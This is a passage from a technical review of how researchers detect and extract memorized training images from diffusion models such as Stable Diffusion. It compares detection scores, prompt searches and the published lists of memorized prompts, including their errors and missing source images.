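While repeating a small version of this search, Webster noticed that the model could produce the copies in a single denoising step. With an ordinary caption, one step from pure noise gives a blur, roughly an average of the many pictures that would fit the words, but with a trigger prompt the result already shows the outlines of the memorized image. A searcher can therefore test a caption for memorization without generating a finished picture.

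Webster turned this into two scores. The denoising confidence score is

DCS(c) = ‖σ₁ε − D(σ₁ε, c)‖²

where c is the caption, ε is random noise, σ₁ is the noise level at the start of a one-step run, and D is the network's estimate of the clean image. The score measures how much the network changes the noise it receives. A caption counts as suspect if its score is above a chosen threshold. The tester has to control the noise that goes in but doesn't need to read the model's weights.

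The edge consistency score is for services that return only pictures, as long as the user can set the number of steps:

ECS(c) = ‖ [ (1/J) Σⱼ Edge(Gen(c, rⱼ, T = 1)) ≥ γ ] ‖²

Gen(c, rⱼ, T = 1) is the image the model generates from caption c and seed rⱼ in one step. Edge turns this image into a map with 1 wherever there is a sharp outline and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the maps over J seeds gives the share of seeds that produce an edge at each pixel. The score is the number of pixels where this share is at least γ. Blurry images have few edges, and ordinary images have edges in different places for different seeds, so both score low.

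The search started from the captions of the 2 million most-duplicated images in the LAION-2B deduplication study. Webster computed the denoising score for every caption on Stable Diffusion 1, kept the top 30,000, and computed the edge score for those with four seeds. On Stable Diffusion 1, the edge score was therefore applied only to captions that the denoising score had already selected. The search on Stable Diffusion 2 did not use that model's internals, so it is the fairer test of what an outsider could do.

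Webster estimates that the edge score needs 2,000 times fewer network evaluations per caption than the earlier search. The earlier search generates 500 images per caption, which takes 8,000 evaluations at 16 denoising steps each, while the edge score takes four. The paper calls 16 steps a conservative assumption because Nasr and colleagues used 50. But they also describe a faster sampling method that cut their computation about tenfold. If this means five steps instead of 50, the reduction is 625-fold (500 × 5 / 4). Across all captions, the earlier search would take 2.8 billion evaluations at 16 steps. The two rounds of scoring take 2.12 million, about 1,300 times fewer, and cover almost six times as many captions. By any of these counts, the scoring needs little enough computation to run on a consumer machine.

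A high score suggests that an image is memorized but doesn't confirm it. Webster generated full images only for the top-ranked captions and checked them for copies of training images using pixel distances, masks and visual inspection. Because nobody labelled the lower-ranked captions, the results measure how precise the scores are but not how many memorized images they miss.

This search found a similar number of verbatim copies to the earlier one. The denoising score was much more precise than the edge score, which also gave high ranks to pictures of textures and plain backgrounds that had the same edges on every seed. Running the 500-picture check on the top-ranked captions removed many of these pictures, and the computation it requires is acceptable for a short list.

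Webster also examined why models reproduce some duplicated images and not others. Duplicates of verbatim-copied images shared the same caption more often than duplicates of other highly duplicated images did. This suggests ranking candidates by how often the same image and caption appear together, rather than by how often the image appears. That ranking would do worse on template copies, however, because comparing whole images finds few duplicates of their sources.

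### The noise-difference score

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a score that costs almost nothing, because it uses numbers that the sampler already computes for guidance. The score is the size of the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, averaged over T steps:

d = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ε(xₜ, p) − ε(xₜ, ∅)‖₂

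Here xₜ is the noisy image at step t, p is the prompt and ∅ is an empty prompt. With an ordinary prompt, much of the picture's layout depends on the starting noise, and the text pulls only moderately. A trigger prompt has to pull any starting noise towards the same picture, so the difference is larger. (At one point the paper says that a score *beneath* the threshold indicates memorization. This is a slip, and anyone who implements the method should flag scores above it.)

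The researchers tested the score on 500 of Webster's trigger prompts and 2,000 other prompts, which they assumed to be free of memorization. They report the AUC, the probability that a random trigger prompt scores higher than a random prompt from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compared the score with a simplified version of the method of Nasr and colleagues, which measures the similarity between several finished images generated from the same prompt.

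| Method | Pictures per prompt | Steps used | AUC | Trigger prompts found at 1% false positives | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise difference | 1 | First | 0.960 | 76.0% | 0.2 |
| Noise difference | 4 | First | 0.990 | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| Noise difference | 32 | First 10 | 0.999 | 98.8% | 15 |
| Similarity of outputs, l2 | 32 | All 50 | 0.681 | 26.6% | 81 |
| Similarity of outputs, SSCD | 16 | All 50 | 0.934 | 52.3% | 40 |

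The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which used 500 images per prompt rather than 32. But a company that wants to check prompts as users type them cannot generate 500 images for each one, and the noise difference is clearly better for this use.

Even with an AUC of 0.990, most captions flagged in a search would be false positives, because trigger prompts are so rare. Suppose that 2 million captions include 500 trigger prompts. With four starting noises and a 1% false positive rate, the score would flag about 456 of them along with about 20,000 other captions, so only about 2% of the flagged captions would be trigger prompts. The score is useful for narrowing 2 million captions to about 20,000, but someone still has to generate and compare images for the captions that remain.

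The figures may also not hold for memorized images in general. The 500 trigger prompts come from a search that selected captions by how strongly the network reacts in a single step, so prompts that cause copying without a strong early reaction were unlikely to be in the test. The 2,000 prompts assumed to be free of memorization include random strings and everyday descriptions from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. Captions of heavily duplicated images that the model does not copy would be a harder test. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) uses stricter controls for its own score: 94 images from LAION-Aesthetics, all of which were in the training data.

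Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, tested whole-image copies and partial copies separately. At a 1% false positive rate, the noise difference at the first step found 93.4% of whole-image copies (AUC 0.979) but only 62.9% of partial copies (AUC 0.918). The score is probably worse at finding partial copies because it adds up the whole picture, so the parts that the model has not memorized dilute the signal. Averaging over the first ten steps raised the detection rate for partial copies to 95.3%, but averaging over all 50 lowered it to 56.0%, so a tester who expects partial copies should stop at about ten.

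To reduce this effect, Chen and colleagues weight each part of the picture by the network's attention to the end-of-prompt marker in the last denoising step. This attention is high over the memorized region of a copy and close to zero in ordinary pictures. With this weighting, the 50-step score found 92.6% of partial copies. However, the weights are available only once the picture is finished, so the method loses the main advantage of a first-step score.

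The same paper criticizes Wen and colleagues for scoring prompts rather than generated pictures, because a trigger prompt produces a copy only on some seeds. If a prompt is labelled memorized but four seeds give four new pictures, a detector that flags them is still counted as correct. Chen and colleagues therefore labelled every generated picture by hand. They also kept only 300 of the 500 prompts, because the others were not prone to copying.

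Later papers also use the results of Webster's search, but not always the same part of them. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) uses 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for version 2, and includes the noise difference among its baselines. *From Modes to Memories* keeps only 70 verbatim and 24 template examples for version 1.4, after removing duplicates and captions paired with the wrong image. Because the test sets differ, AUCs from these papers are not directly comparable.

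### Images that these searches miss

The largest gap in coverage is among rarely repeated images, because both large searches began with the most-duplicated ones. Nasr and colleagues tried to fill this gap by searching 10,000 outliers, without success. They ranked the training images by average CLIP distance to their 1,000 nearest neighbours, on the theory that a model is more likely to store an unusual image individually.

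This failure is only weak evidence that unusual images are safer than duplicated ones. Even among the most-duplicated images, the model reproduced only 94 in 350,000 within the distance threshold. If outliers were memorized at that rate, a search of 10,000 would find 2.7 on average, and none about 7% of the time. The result does make a much higher rate among outliers unlikely, but we can infer little from it about the great majority of training images, which are neither outliers nor heavily duplicated.

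A deduplication index can also miss partial duplicates, because it compares whole images. Webster still found template copies, because the scores depend on what the model has memorized, whether or not the whole image recurs. But Webster didn't score families of partial duplicates that had too few whole-image duplicates to reach the top 2 million captions.

The pixel comparison at the last stage can reject a copy that cropping has shifted or scaled, even when the caption scores high and the copy is obvious to a person. Rechecking the top-ranked captions with SSCD would probably recover some of these copies.

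All of these searches also try only captions from the training data, so *The Null Is the Hard Part* treats the images that an audit confirms from a candidate list as a lower bound on what the model has memorized. The searches cannot be run without access to those captions. Hong, Oh and Sung (2024) wrote *MemBench* while LAION was offline, so they considered both large searches impossible to repeat. (They also give the number of captions that Webster scored as 20 million, ten times the figure in Webster's own paper.) The captions are permanently unavailable for a model whose developer keeps the training set private.

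## Finding memorized images without the training set

Searches that use LAION take candidate prompts from its captions and compare the generated pictures with its images to find copies. If a model's training set is secret or withdrawn, the tester needs substitutes for both. Instead of captions, researchers have tried prompts built by an algorithm, the names of everyday products, and methods that need no prompt. To confirm copies, they mostly look for the same picture on the web.

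### Building trigger prompts word by word

To compile their known set, MemBench, Hong and colleagues searched for prompts that maximize the noise-difference score of Wen and colleagues, D(p), which is high when a prompt p pulls hard on the first denoising step. There are far too many possible prompts to score them all, so the search draws prompts at random with probability

π(p) = e^(D(p)/K) / Z

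Physicists use the same formula for the probability of finding a system in a given state, with −D(p) as the state's energy. High-scoring prompts are the likeliest. The temperature K sets how much likelier they are: if two scores differ by K, the better prompt is about 2.7 times as probable. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z would require the score of every possible prompt, but a method called Gibbs sampling avoids this by changing one word at a time:

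1. Start with a sentence of n blanks.
2. Pick a position at random and blank out any word there.
3. Use BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to list the Q words that fit best.
4. Compute D for the prompt with each of these words, and choose one with probability proportional to e^(D/K).
5. Repeat from step 2, keeping the best prompt so far, until its score passes a preset threshold.

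Step 4 sometimes picks a lower-scoring word, so the search can move on from a prompt that no single change would improve. BERT proposes words that are likely in context, so the search probably rarely finds an unusual name such as Lotz.

A high score alone does not show that the model has copied an image. Hong and colleagues therefore generate 100 pictures from each finished prompt, group them by SSCD similarity, and keep groups of at least 20. They search for these pictures with TinEye, a reverse image search service that finds web pages showing the same picture, and a person checks the results. The minimum of 20 favours prompts that produce the copy reliably. A prompt that produces it on 10% of seeds has only about a 1 in 500 chance of yielding at least 20 copies in 100 pictures.

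On one A100 graphics card, this search took 2.08 hours per memorized image. The researchers compared it with four alternatives that used the same score. One scored 13 million prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts people entered into Stable Diffusion, and tested the 200 best, which took 5.7 hours per image. ConZIC, a captioning method adapted to the task, took 3.81 hours. Two other ways of optimizing text, ZeroCap and PEZ, found no memorized images.

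Hong and colleagues also call their method more efficient than the searches that use LAION, but they did not run those searches for comparison. The claim is plausible for the search in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. At two seconds per picture, generating its 175 million pictures would take about 97,000 GPU-hours, or 890 for each memorized image found. The paper's faster sampling method would cut both figures to a tenth. The claim is less clear for Webster's search, since scoring the captions would take only about 12 GPU-hours at the same speed, before deduplication and the final checks. A tester who has the captions should probably still start with them.

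The second stage of MemBench's search looks for more prompts that trigger the images already found. It starts from trigger prompts that the first stage or Webster had found, and runs a separate chain of word changes from each position in the sentence. From the results, the researchers choose 20 varied prompts per original, which is why MemBench has about 20 prompts for every memorized image in Stable Diffusion 1. The extra prompts help check whether a countermeasure works only on one exact wording, but 20 prompts for one photograph are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about a model.

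### Everyday product names

Few people would type the prompts that such a search finds. Yarkoni and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary prompts also produce copies. They started from the guess that template families come from print-on-demand shops, which use software to paste a customer's design onto stock photographs of shirts, rugs and phone cases. This results in thousands of pictures across many sites that differ only in the design and have captions that share a product name.

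The researchers asked ChatGPT for print-on-demand sites likely to be in LAION-5B. They collected product names from snapshots of these sites dated March 2021, because the last web crawl that went into LAION-5B was from April 2021. This gave 108 phrases, such as "Shower Curtain" and "Unisex T-Shirt". To make the designs vary, they put a short description in front, such as "Galaxy", "Floral" or "blue", and generated 25 to 50 pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The total was about 11,400 pictures, or 106 per phrase. (With all six descriptions for every phrase, it would have been at least 16,200, so some phrases must have had fewer.)

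To find copies, they used a segmentation network to mask the part of each picture that a customer could redesign. They compared the rest by CLIP embedding and treated as few as two pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as suspect. The segmentation often failed, so they also checked the pictures by eye. They traced sources with Google Lens and another reverse image search, and by browsing the shops' product pages.

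Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one template, and the researchers identified 67 templates in total. The number of templates rose steadily as they tested more phrases, so a longer list would probably have produced more. Some copies appeared only once among the pictures for a phrase, so a search that requires 10 or 20 matching pictures would have missed them. Several product names could produce the same template, and a single name could produce several templates.

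Yarkoni and colleagues compare the 67 templates they found from 108 phrases with the 109 images that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* found using 350,000 captions. The comparison makes the newer method look better than it is, because that method accepts looser copies and relies on people to spot them. The newer paper's user study with 70 volunteers supports the visual judgments, but the volunteers could not know whether a source image had been in the training data.

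Who appears in the copies is more worrying than how many copies there are. Somebody who types "Ann Graham Lotz" is asking for a picture of her, but the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person who had modelled for a shop. A user would reasonably assume that the face was invented.

To see whether people really enter such prompts, the researchers searched two collections of prompts for the same phrases. They found them in 818 of 1.8 million DiffusionDB prompts (0.05%) and in 12,706 of 7.13 million prompts from Midjourney, a commercial generator (0.18%). They then generated images from 15 of the shortest matching DiffusionDB prompts and 20 of the shortest from Midjourney. Seven of the 15 and eight of the 20 produced template copies, including "Walter White wall mural". Prompts that people have used can therefore cause accidental copying. These shares can't be applied to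 all prompts with a product name, because a short prompt leaves more of the picture to the model and is probably more likely to produce a template copy.

Automatic detectors perform poorly on this kind of copying. Yarkoni and colleagues tested one based on the attention weighting of Chen, Liu and colleagues, using its default threshold. It found 72% of the template copies, but only 52% of the pictures it flagged were copies. These figures and its overall accuracy of 59.5% imply that it flagged about half of the pictures that were not copies. MemBench's search depends on a related score, so it may well miss many prompts that produce template copies.

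### Searching without prompts

With access to a model's weights, a tester can do without prompts altogether. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIDE*, start from the idea that a model's own output contains clumps of similar pictures, and that memorized images are likely to lie in the dense ones. SIDE, short for surrogate conditional data extraction, works as follows:

1. Generate a large set of pictures with the model.
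2. Sort them into 100 clusters by their SSCD descriptions, and drop the clusters whose members are not much alike.
3. Fine-tune the model on these pictures, with the cluster number taking the place of a caption. For Stable Diffusion, this means training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.
4. Pick a cluster at random, generate a picture for its number, and repeat.

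The cluster number is the surrogate condition, and it can steer the model towards a narrower group of images than most captions do. The fine-tuning uses only the model's own output, so any training image the fine-tuned model reproduces must already have been stored in the original weights.

For their LAION experiment, the researchers generated 512,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared them with MemBench's memorized images. The baseline in the table also steers generation, but without SIDE's clusters. The numbers of distinct images are calculated from the published percentages, which are heavily rounded.

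| SSCD similarity | Share of pictures, SIDE | Share of pictures, baseline | Distinct images, SIDE | Distinct images, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 2.221% | 0.371% | about 67 | about 31 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.805% | 0.247% | about 36 | about 20 |
| 0.6 or more | 0.131% | 0.096% | about 31 | about 15 |

Generating without any condition gave 0.000% in every row. SIDE's sixfold lead in the top row is the least informative result, because scores between 0.4 and 0.5 include both template copies and pictures that are merely similar. Among the clearest copies, SIDE found about twice as many distinct images as the baseline. The experiment could not measure whether SIDE found anything new, because a perfect copy of an image missing from MemBench would have counted as a miss. It shows that SIDE can recover known memorized images without their prompts, but not how many unknown ones it would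 find.

In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a membership inference score to steer each generated image towards likely training data. On CIFAR-10 they extracted 141 images, compared with 96 in their own run of SIDE. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 they extracted 27, compared with 7 and 5 for two versions of the older generate-and-compare method. The Stable Diffusion experiment used the captions of 500 heavily duplicated LAION images and checked the results against LAION, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a closed dataset.

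*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes a third method, which needs neither fine-tuning nor a membership score. It starts with any picture, partially noises it, denoises it with an empty prompt, and repeats the cycle on the result 10,000 times. Most pictures keep changing, but one that stays nearly the same for hundreds of cycles is a candidate memorized image. With moderate noise, Stable Diffusion 1.4 settled on shop logos and a photo site's "picture unavailable" placeholder. With more noise, it settled on bags and furnished rooms, one of which lasted for over 2,000 cycles. With very little noise, the result was usually a blank or a simple pattern, so stability alone does not prove memorization.

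Sharma and Martiniani also tested the method on known memorized images, generating each one with its trigger prompt and then removing the prompt. The Lotz portrait persisted for another 1,000 cycles in four of five runs, but a memorized photograph from a news story about the footballer Freddy Adu did not persist in any. A search without prompts would therefore probably miss some images that the right prompt easily produces. The method also requires control over the noising and denoising steps, so it can't be used on a service that returns only finished pictures. Sharma and Martiniani have not measured what share of the memorized images it finds.

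### What a match on the web proves

Hong and colleagues describe their reverse image search as "regarding the web as the training set". Sharma and Martiniani also used reverse image search to confirm the memorized images they found in Stable Diffusion, and SIDE's LAION experiment relies on the same assumption, that the web can stand in for the training set, because it uses MemBench. But today's web includes images the model never trained on and is missing some that were in its training data.

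A match shows that the picture exists outside the model. If the picture is a detailed photograph and the page is older than the training data, the model almost certainly trained on some copy of it, because such a close likeness is unlikely to arise by chance. Sharma and Martiniani retrieved their matches in May 2026, five years after the last crawl for LAION-5B, so a matching page could show a picture that the model itself had generated. An archived snapshot of the page from before the crawl, like those Yarkoni and colleagues used to collect product names, rules this out.

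Even if an image appears on an old web page, the developer may have used a different copy. To find images that were not in LAION-2B-en, *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) compared each candidate with up to 40 similar images from the dataset, and rejected about 75% because a likely duplicate was already there. The true share of duplicates may be lower, since the paper used only CLIP embeddings to identify them, but images from outside the dataset clearly often have a copy in it. A tester who finds the source image on a shop's website therefore can't conclude that the training copy came from that shop or had the same caption.

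A match is weaker evidence of memorization when the picture is simple or generic. A reverse image search returns the closest of a huge number of pictures, which will often look similar without any copying. *The Null Is the Hard Part* measured a related effect with control captions. In 38% of cases, the generated picture was closer to the image belonging to its caption than to at least 95% of random images, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The caption describes the image, so the two look alike even without copying.

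A failed lookup is even weaker evidence, because the page may have disappeared, the search service may never have indexed it, or the copy may be too distorted to match. People had confirmed all of MemBench's source images for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the web, but a few years later, by October 2026, only 61 were still retrievable. Yarkoni and colleagues found no source for a picture of a tank top whose background matched a known T-shirt template. Either a shop had used that background for tank tops too, or the model had carried it over from the T-shirts.

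Searching the web could not settle this, so the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on their own pictures of coffee mugs. The prompt "skg Tea Cup" then produced images that blended the mug backgrounds, or at least their colours and textures, although the fine-tuning pictures contained no tea cups. A model can evidently combine a template with a product that never appeared in it, and no search will find a single source for the whole generated picture.

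Lookup failures also distort the list of confirmed images. Shops and brands keep their pictures online, while a private person may have had a photograph taken down. A list of only confirmed matches will therefore lean towards products and logos, and may leave out the images that matter most for privacy. A tester should list the unmatched groups of near-identical pictures separately, as suspected copies with no known source.

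Some evidence suggests that web matches are usually right. Two of the rooms that Sharma and Martiniani found are scenes that Somepalli and colleagues had already traced to duplicated images in LAION. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but a tester can estimate how often the lookup misses a real source by running it on copies whose LAION sources are known. Running it on pictures generated from control captions shows how often it returns a convincing match for a picture that is not a copy.

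## The published lists of memorized images: contents, errors and lost links

Most testers run the prompts from a published list, usually Webster's or MemBench, through the model they want to test. This saves them a great deal of work searching for memorized images, but the lists contain far fewer distinct images than prompts. Some of the prompts do not work reliably, and many of the source images have disappeared from the web.

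### What each list contains

The oldest collection comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes, Milad Nasr and colleagues, who extracted the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They identified 94 by pixel distance and the rest by eye. Other papers often call these the Carlini images. In *GenAI Confessions*, Bohacek and Farid (2025) reused 74 memorized images from this work, with their original LAION captions, to test a membership inference method. Their controls were pictures that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 generated from the same captions.

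This gives control images with matching subjects, but the captions are still trigger prompts. The method generates variations of a given picture while reducing that picture's influence step by step. In one example that began with a DALL-E picture, Stable Diffusion returned the memorized image once the DALL-E picture had no influence left. Testers who need control captions therefore need another source for them. Bohacek and Farid also used 10 images that Midjourney version 6 appears to have memorized, many of them pictures of celebrities.

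Webster's list for Stable Diffusion 1 has 500 captions, of which 345 are labelled as producing verbatim, template or retrieval copies. The other 155 are candidates without a confirmed copy. Hintersdorf and colleagues took their 500 prompts from Wen and colleagues, who collected them with Webster's tool, so papers that credit either source probably use the same captions. A second list has 219 captions for Stable Diffusion 2.

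MemBench has 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for version 2. It also covers DeepFloyd IF, an open model that generates images in several stages, and Realistic Vision, a community-made variant of Stable Diffusion 1. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, report that the 3,000 prompts are not labeled by kind of copy and that the prompts for version 2 are not public. Webster's 219 prompts are therefore the practical choice for version 2. Kim and No combined parts of both lists into a stricter set of 458 prompts.

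| List | Model | Prompts | Distinct images | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One caption per image | 94 by pixel distance | None |
| Bohacek and Farid | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74 | 74 | None |
| Webster | Stable Diffusion 1 | 500 (345 labelled) | 111 | Verbatim, template, retrieval |
| Webster | Stable Diffusion 2 | 219 | 25 | Verbatim, template |
| Webster | DeepFloyd IF | 162 | 17 | By kind of copy |
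| Webster | Realistic Vision | 354 | 119 | By kind of copy |
| MemBench | Stable Diffusion 1 | 3,000 | 151 | None |
| MemBench | Stable Diffusion 2 | 1,500 | 55 | None |
| MemBench | DeepFloyd IF | 309 | 51 | None |
| MemBench | Realistic Vision | 1,352 | 148 | None |
| Kim and No | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 458 | Not given | All verbatim |

The distinct-image counts for Webster's list and MemBench come from Hong and colleagues, who counted pictures with the same layout as one image. By their figures, MemBench has about nine times as many working prompts as Webster's list for Stable Diffusion 1, but only 36% more distinct images. For Stable Diffusion 2, it has more than twice as many distinct images.

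The number of prompts per image also varies widely. For the 61 MemBench images that *The Null Is the Hard Part* could still retrieve, it ranged from 1 to 138, with a median of 21. An average over prompts therefore gives some images far more weight than others.

Many of the memorized images in MemBench show people or commercial products, and some are artwork such as brand logos. Hong and colleagues used reverse image search to trace several to shirts and rugs that were still on sale. The verbatim prompts that Kim and No print are mostly entertainment headlines, such as those about Emma Watson joining a film or Ethan Hawke playing the jazz musician Chet Baker, and titles of podcasts and talks. Template prompts are more often names of products such as rugs, flooring and iPhone cases.

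The verbatim prompts are therefore more useful for testing whether a model reproduces press photographs and portraits, and the template prompts for testing whether it reproduces product photography. Neither group is much use for testing whether it reproduces pictures of private people, because most of the people named are public figures. Pictures of public figures appear on many websites, so a search that started from duplicates was more likely to find them.

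Anyone copying the prompts should keep their exact text. Many are raw web captions, and some still contain the HTML tags that put a film title in italics, so a script that cleans up the text would change the prompt the model receives. The prompts are short. Those in Webster's first list have 4 to 38 tokens (words or parts of words), and those in MemBench have 5 to 38.

### Counts that disagree

Papers give different counts of the prompts in Webster's lists. In their introduction, Hong and colleagues give 345 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 218 for version 2, but their table of counts has 325 and 210. They do not explain the difference, though the lower figures may leave out prompts they could not confirm. Kim and No give 345 and 219. It's safest to count the rows in the file used and report that number.

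The figures for template prompts also contain an error. Kim and No divide the 345 labelled prompts into 86 verbatim, 30 retrieval and 219 template prompts, which add up to only 335. A count of 229 template prompts would give the correct total. The number 219 was probably copied by mistake from the version 2 list, which has that many prompts. The breakdown for version 2, 4 verbatim and 215 template prompts, adds up correctly.

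The number of distinct images differs more. Webster's results for Stable Diffusion 1 total 153 copies of all three kinds, while Hong and colleagues count 111 distinct images on the same list. For Realistic Vision, the figures are 137 and 119. The two papers agree on 25 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 17 for DeepFloyd IF.

Retrieval copies probably explain most of the difference between the two papers' counts. Webster found 37 of them with Stable Diffusion 1 and 15 with Realistic Vision, where the counts differ by 42 and 18, and none with the two models on which the papers agree. The image in a retrieval copy may already be on the list under its own caption. Hong and colleagues merged repeated images, so they would not have counted it again. The figure of 111 is better for a tester who wants to know how many different pictures a model reproduces.

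For Stable Diffusion 2, *The Null Is the Hard Part* reports much higher numbers. The researchers found live source images for 197 of the 219 prompts. Merging near-duplicates left 164 different images, mostly product photographs from Shaw Floors. Grouping these at an SSCD similarity of at least 0.5 gave 56 template families, 38 of them with only one member.

The 56 families include every candidate source image, whether or not the model copies it, while Webster's 25 includes only copies that Webster confirmed. When the researchers tested the 56 families, they found copying in 27. That is close to Webster's 25, but the two counts may not cover the same templates.

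### Prompts that do not reliably produce copies

Kim and No argue that a considerable share of Webster's 500 prompts do not reliably trigger a copy of the listed image, although many papers use all 500 as if they did. Some prompts produce the copy only on certain seeds, some give badly degraded pictures, and others reproduce a different training image. Their examples include "33 Screenshots of Musicians in Videogames", several captions for computer icons, and "Anzell Blue/Gray Area Rug by Andover Mills".

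The rug prompt may still produce a template copy with a different rug, which a comparison with the listed image alone would miss.

To get a cleaner set, Kim and No kept only the 86 verbatim prompts from Webster's list and added 372 from MemBench. Each added prompt had to meet two conditions:

- It reproduces a single training image.
- Its outputs from 10 different seeds all have an SSCD similarity of at least 0.5 to that image.

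This set is a good positive control because nearly every prompt should make the original model produce a copy. On average, outputs from different seeds for the same prompt were almost indistinguishable. But the set leaves out template copies and prompts that only occasionally produce a copy, so a model that passes may still produce template copies or copy occasionally. The set also keeps MemBench's repetition of images. At 20 prompts per image, the 372 added prompts would cover only about 19 different images.

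The filter was also stricter for the MemBench prompts than for Webster's. Webster compared outputs from several seeds with the training image and kept the closest match, so a single good copy was enough for a verbatim label. A tester who needs prompts that reproduce the image on every seed can run Webster's 86 through the same 10-seed check.

Other researchers have selected their own subsets of the 500. Chen and colleagues used 300 prompts, and *From Modes to Memories* used 94 examples. Two papers that both report using "Webster's prompts" may therefore have tested quite different sets.

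The labels also vary. Hintersdorf and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt and labeled the prompt "verbatim" if at least one scored above 0.7 on SSCD against the prompt's source image. They labeled all other prompts "template", so that group includes many of the 155 prompts for which Webster confirmed no copy. This may be another reason why the group's median similarity to the source images was only 0.04.

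*How Diffusion Models Memorize* uses the same threshold with 20 pictures per prompt, but labels prompts that never pass it as normal. Of 446 prompts, 135 passed and 311 did not. A prompt that always returns the same furnished room with a different carpet can therefore be labeled memorized in the other paper and normal in this one, where a detector that flags it would be counted as wrong.

The 135 prompts that passed also outnumber Webster's 86 verbatim prompts by more than half. Some of the additional prompts probably produce shifted or cropped verbatim copies that Webster's pixel comparison missed. Others may produce template copies with a small variable region. Neither set of labels is reliable enough to use unchecked, so a tester who reports results by kind of copy should label at least a sample by eye.

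MemBench also has weak prompts, even though people checked its source images. When Hong and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any countermeasure, 45% of the generated pictures scored above 0.5 on SSCD. *The Null Is the Hard Part* compared the typical output for each of the 61 images still available with outputs from control captions. At a 5% false-discovery rate, 36 images stood out from the controls, with a median similarity to their sources of 0.455. The other 25 did not, and their median similarity was 0.076, hardly more than the 0.057 for the controls.

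MemBench may still be right about the 25. When the researchers judged each image by the best of 12 outputs instead of the typical one, about 46 of the 61 stood out, so the model evidently copies some of the images only occasionally. The remaining 15 or so are doubtful. Their prompts may produce copies too rarely for one to appear in 12 outputs, or the model may reproduce a different picture from the same template family.

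MemBench is also a poor choice for a strict pixel test, because most of the copying was of layouts. Only 39 of 1,826 generated pictures (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and these reproduced just five images.

Papers disagree about whether the deduplicated models have any memorized prompts to list. Hintersdorf and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF with Webster's tools and their own score and found no properly memorized prompts, but Webster and MemBench list hundreds. Nearly all of Webster's prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 produce template copies, so the papers probably differ on what counts as memorized.

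### Source images that have disappeared

LAION contains links to images rather than the images themselves, so a known set based on it loses source images when websites close or reorganize. In 2024, Hintersdorf and colleagues reported that 16 of Webster's 500 source images were no longer available, and they classified those prompts by hand. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* uses all 446 available pairs, which implies that 54 were missing. *Webster Memorized GT Images*, an undated dataset on Hugging Face, contains 351 of the images and attributes the absence of the other 149 to dead LAION links.

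The number of images found evidently depends on how people looked as well as when. The reported losses rise from 3% to 11% to 30%, yet Di and colleagues, in a 2026 paper, could still download 498 source images. One group may try only the link in the LAION entry, while another may have an older download, use a web archive, or find a duplicate on a different site. An annual rate of loss calculated from these figures would therefore be unreliable.

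The number of source images recovered can depend heavily on the search method. *The Null Is the Hard Part* recovered only 61 of the 151 source images for MemBench, about 40%. For Webster's Stable Diffusion 2 list, it found a live image for 90% of the prompts by searching the captions of LAION's most-duplicated images and trying the matching links, even though that list was older.

Searching for duplicates is a sensible way to replace a lost image, since most verbatim copies come from images that appeared on many pages. It works less well for templates, such as the same room shown with different floorings, because their captions are so similar that the search can easily return the wrong version. A replacement should count as a candidate until someone has compared it with the model's output.

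Even a working link may not lead to the original image. A shop may have put a new photograph at the old address, or the site may return a placeholder instead of an error. Before using a downloaded image as a source, the tester should generate the copy with the original model and check that the two match.

If the source image can't be found, a picture generated by the original model can sometimes replace it. Kim and No did this for all their prompts, comparing each output with the original model's picture. This comparison shows whether a change to the model has stopped it producing the same picture, but it shows copying of a training image only if someone had already confirmed that the original model's picture was a copy.

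Missing images also change the measured copying rate. Suppose a model copies 100 of the 484 source images available to one tester, 90 of which are among the 351 available to another. The first tester reports a rate of 21% and the second 26% for the same model. *Webster Memorized GT Images* keeps all 500 rows in its index and marks the unavailable images as missing. Publishing such an index with the results lets other testers recalculate the rate on the images available to both.

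### LAION's withdrawal and reissue

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. They had compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, and child-protection organizations confirmed about a thousand of the matches. LAION took the dataset offline that month.

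LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B, in August 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which both keep lists of known abuse images, had helped LAION find 2,236 links to remove. LAION treats this as an upper limit on the number of working links, since many were probably dead already.

The reissue made the captions available again, so the searches that Hong and colleagues considered impossible to repeat are possible in principle, though many of the images are gone. However, Re-LAION-5B has about 5.5 billion entries, compared with 5.85 billion in the original, and the removed abuse links account for only a small part of the difference. An image missing from the reissue may still have been in Stable Diffusion's training data.

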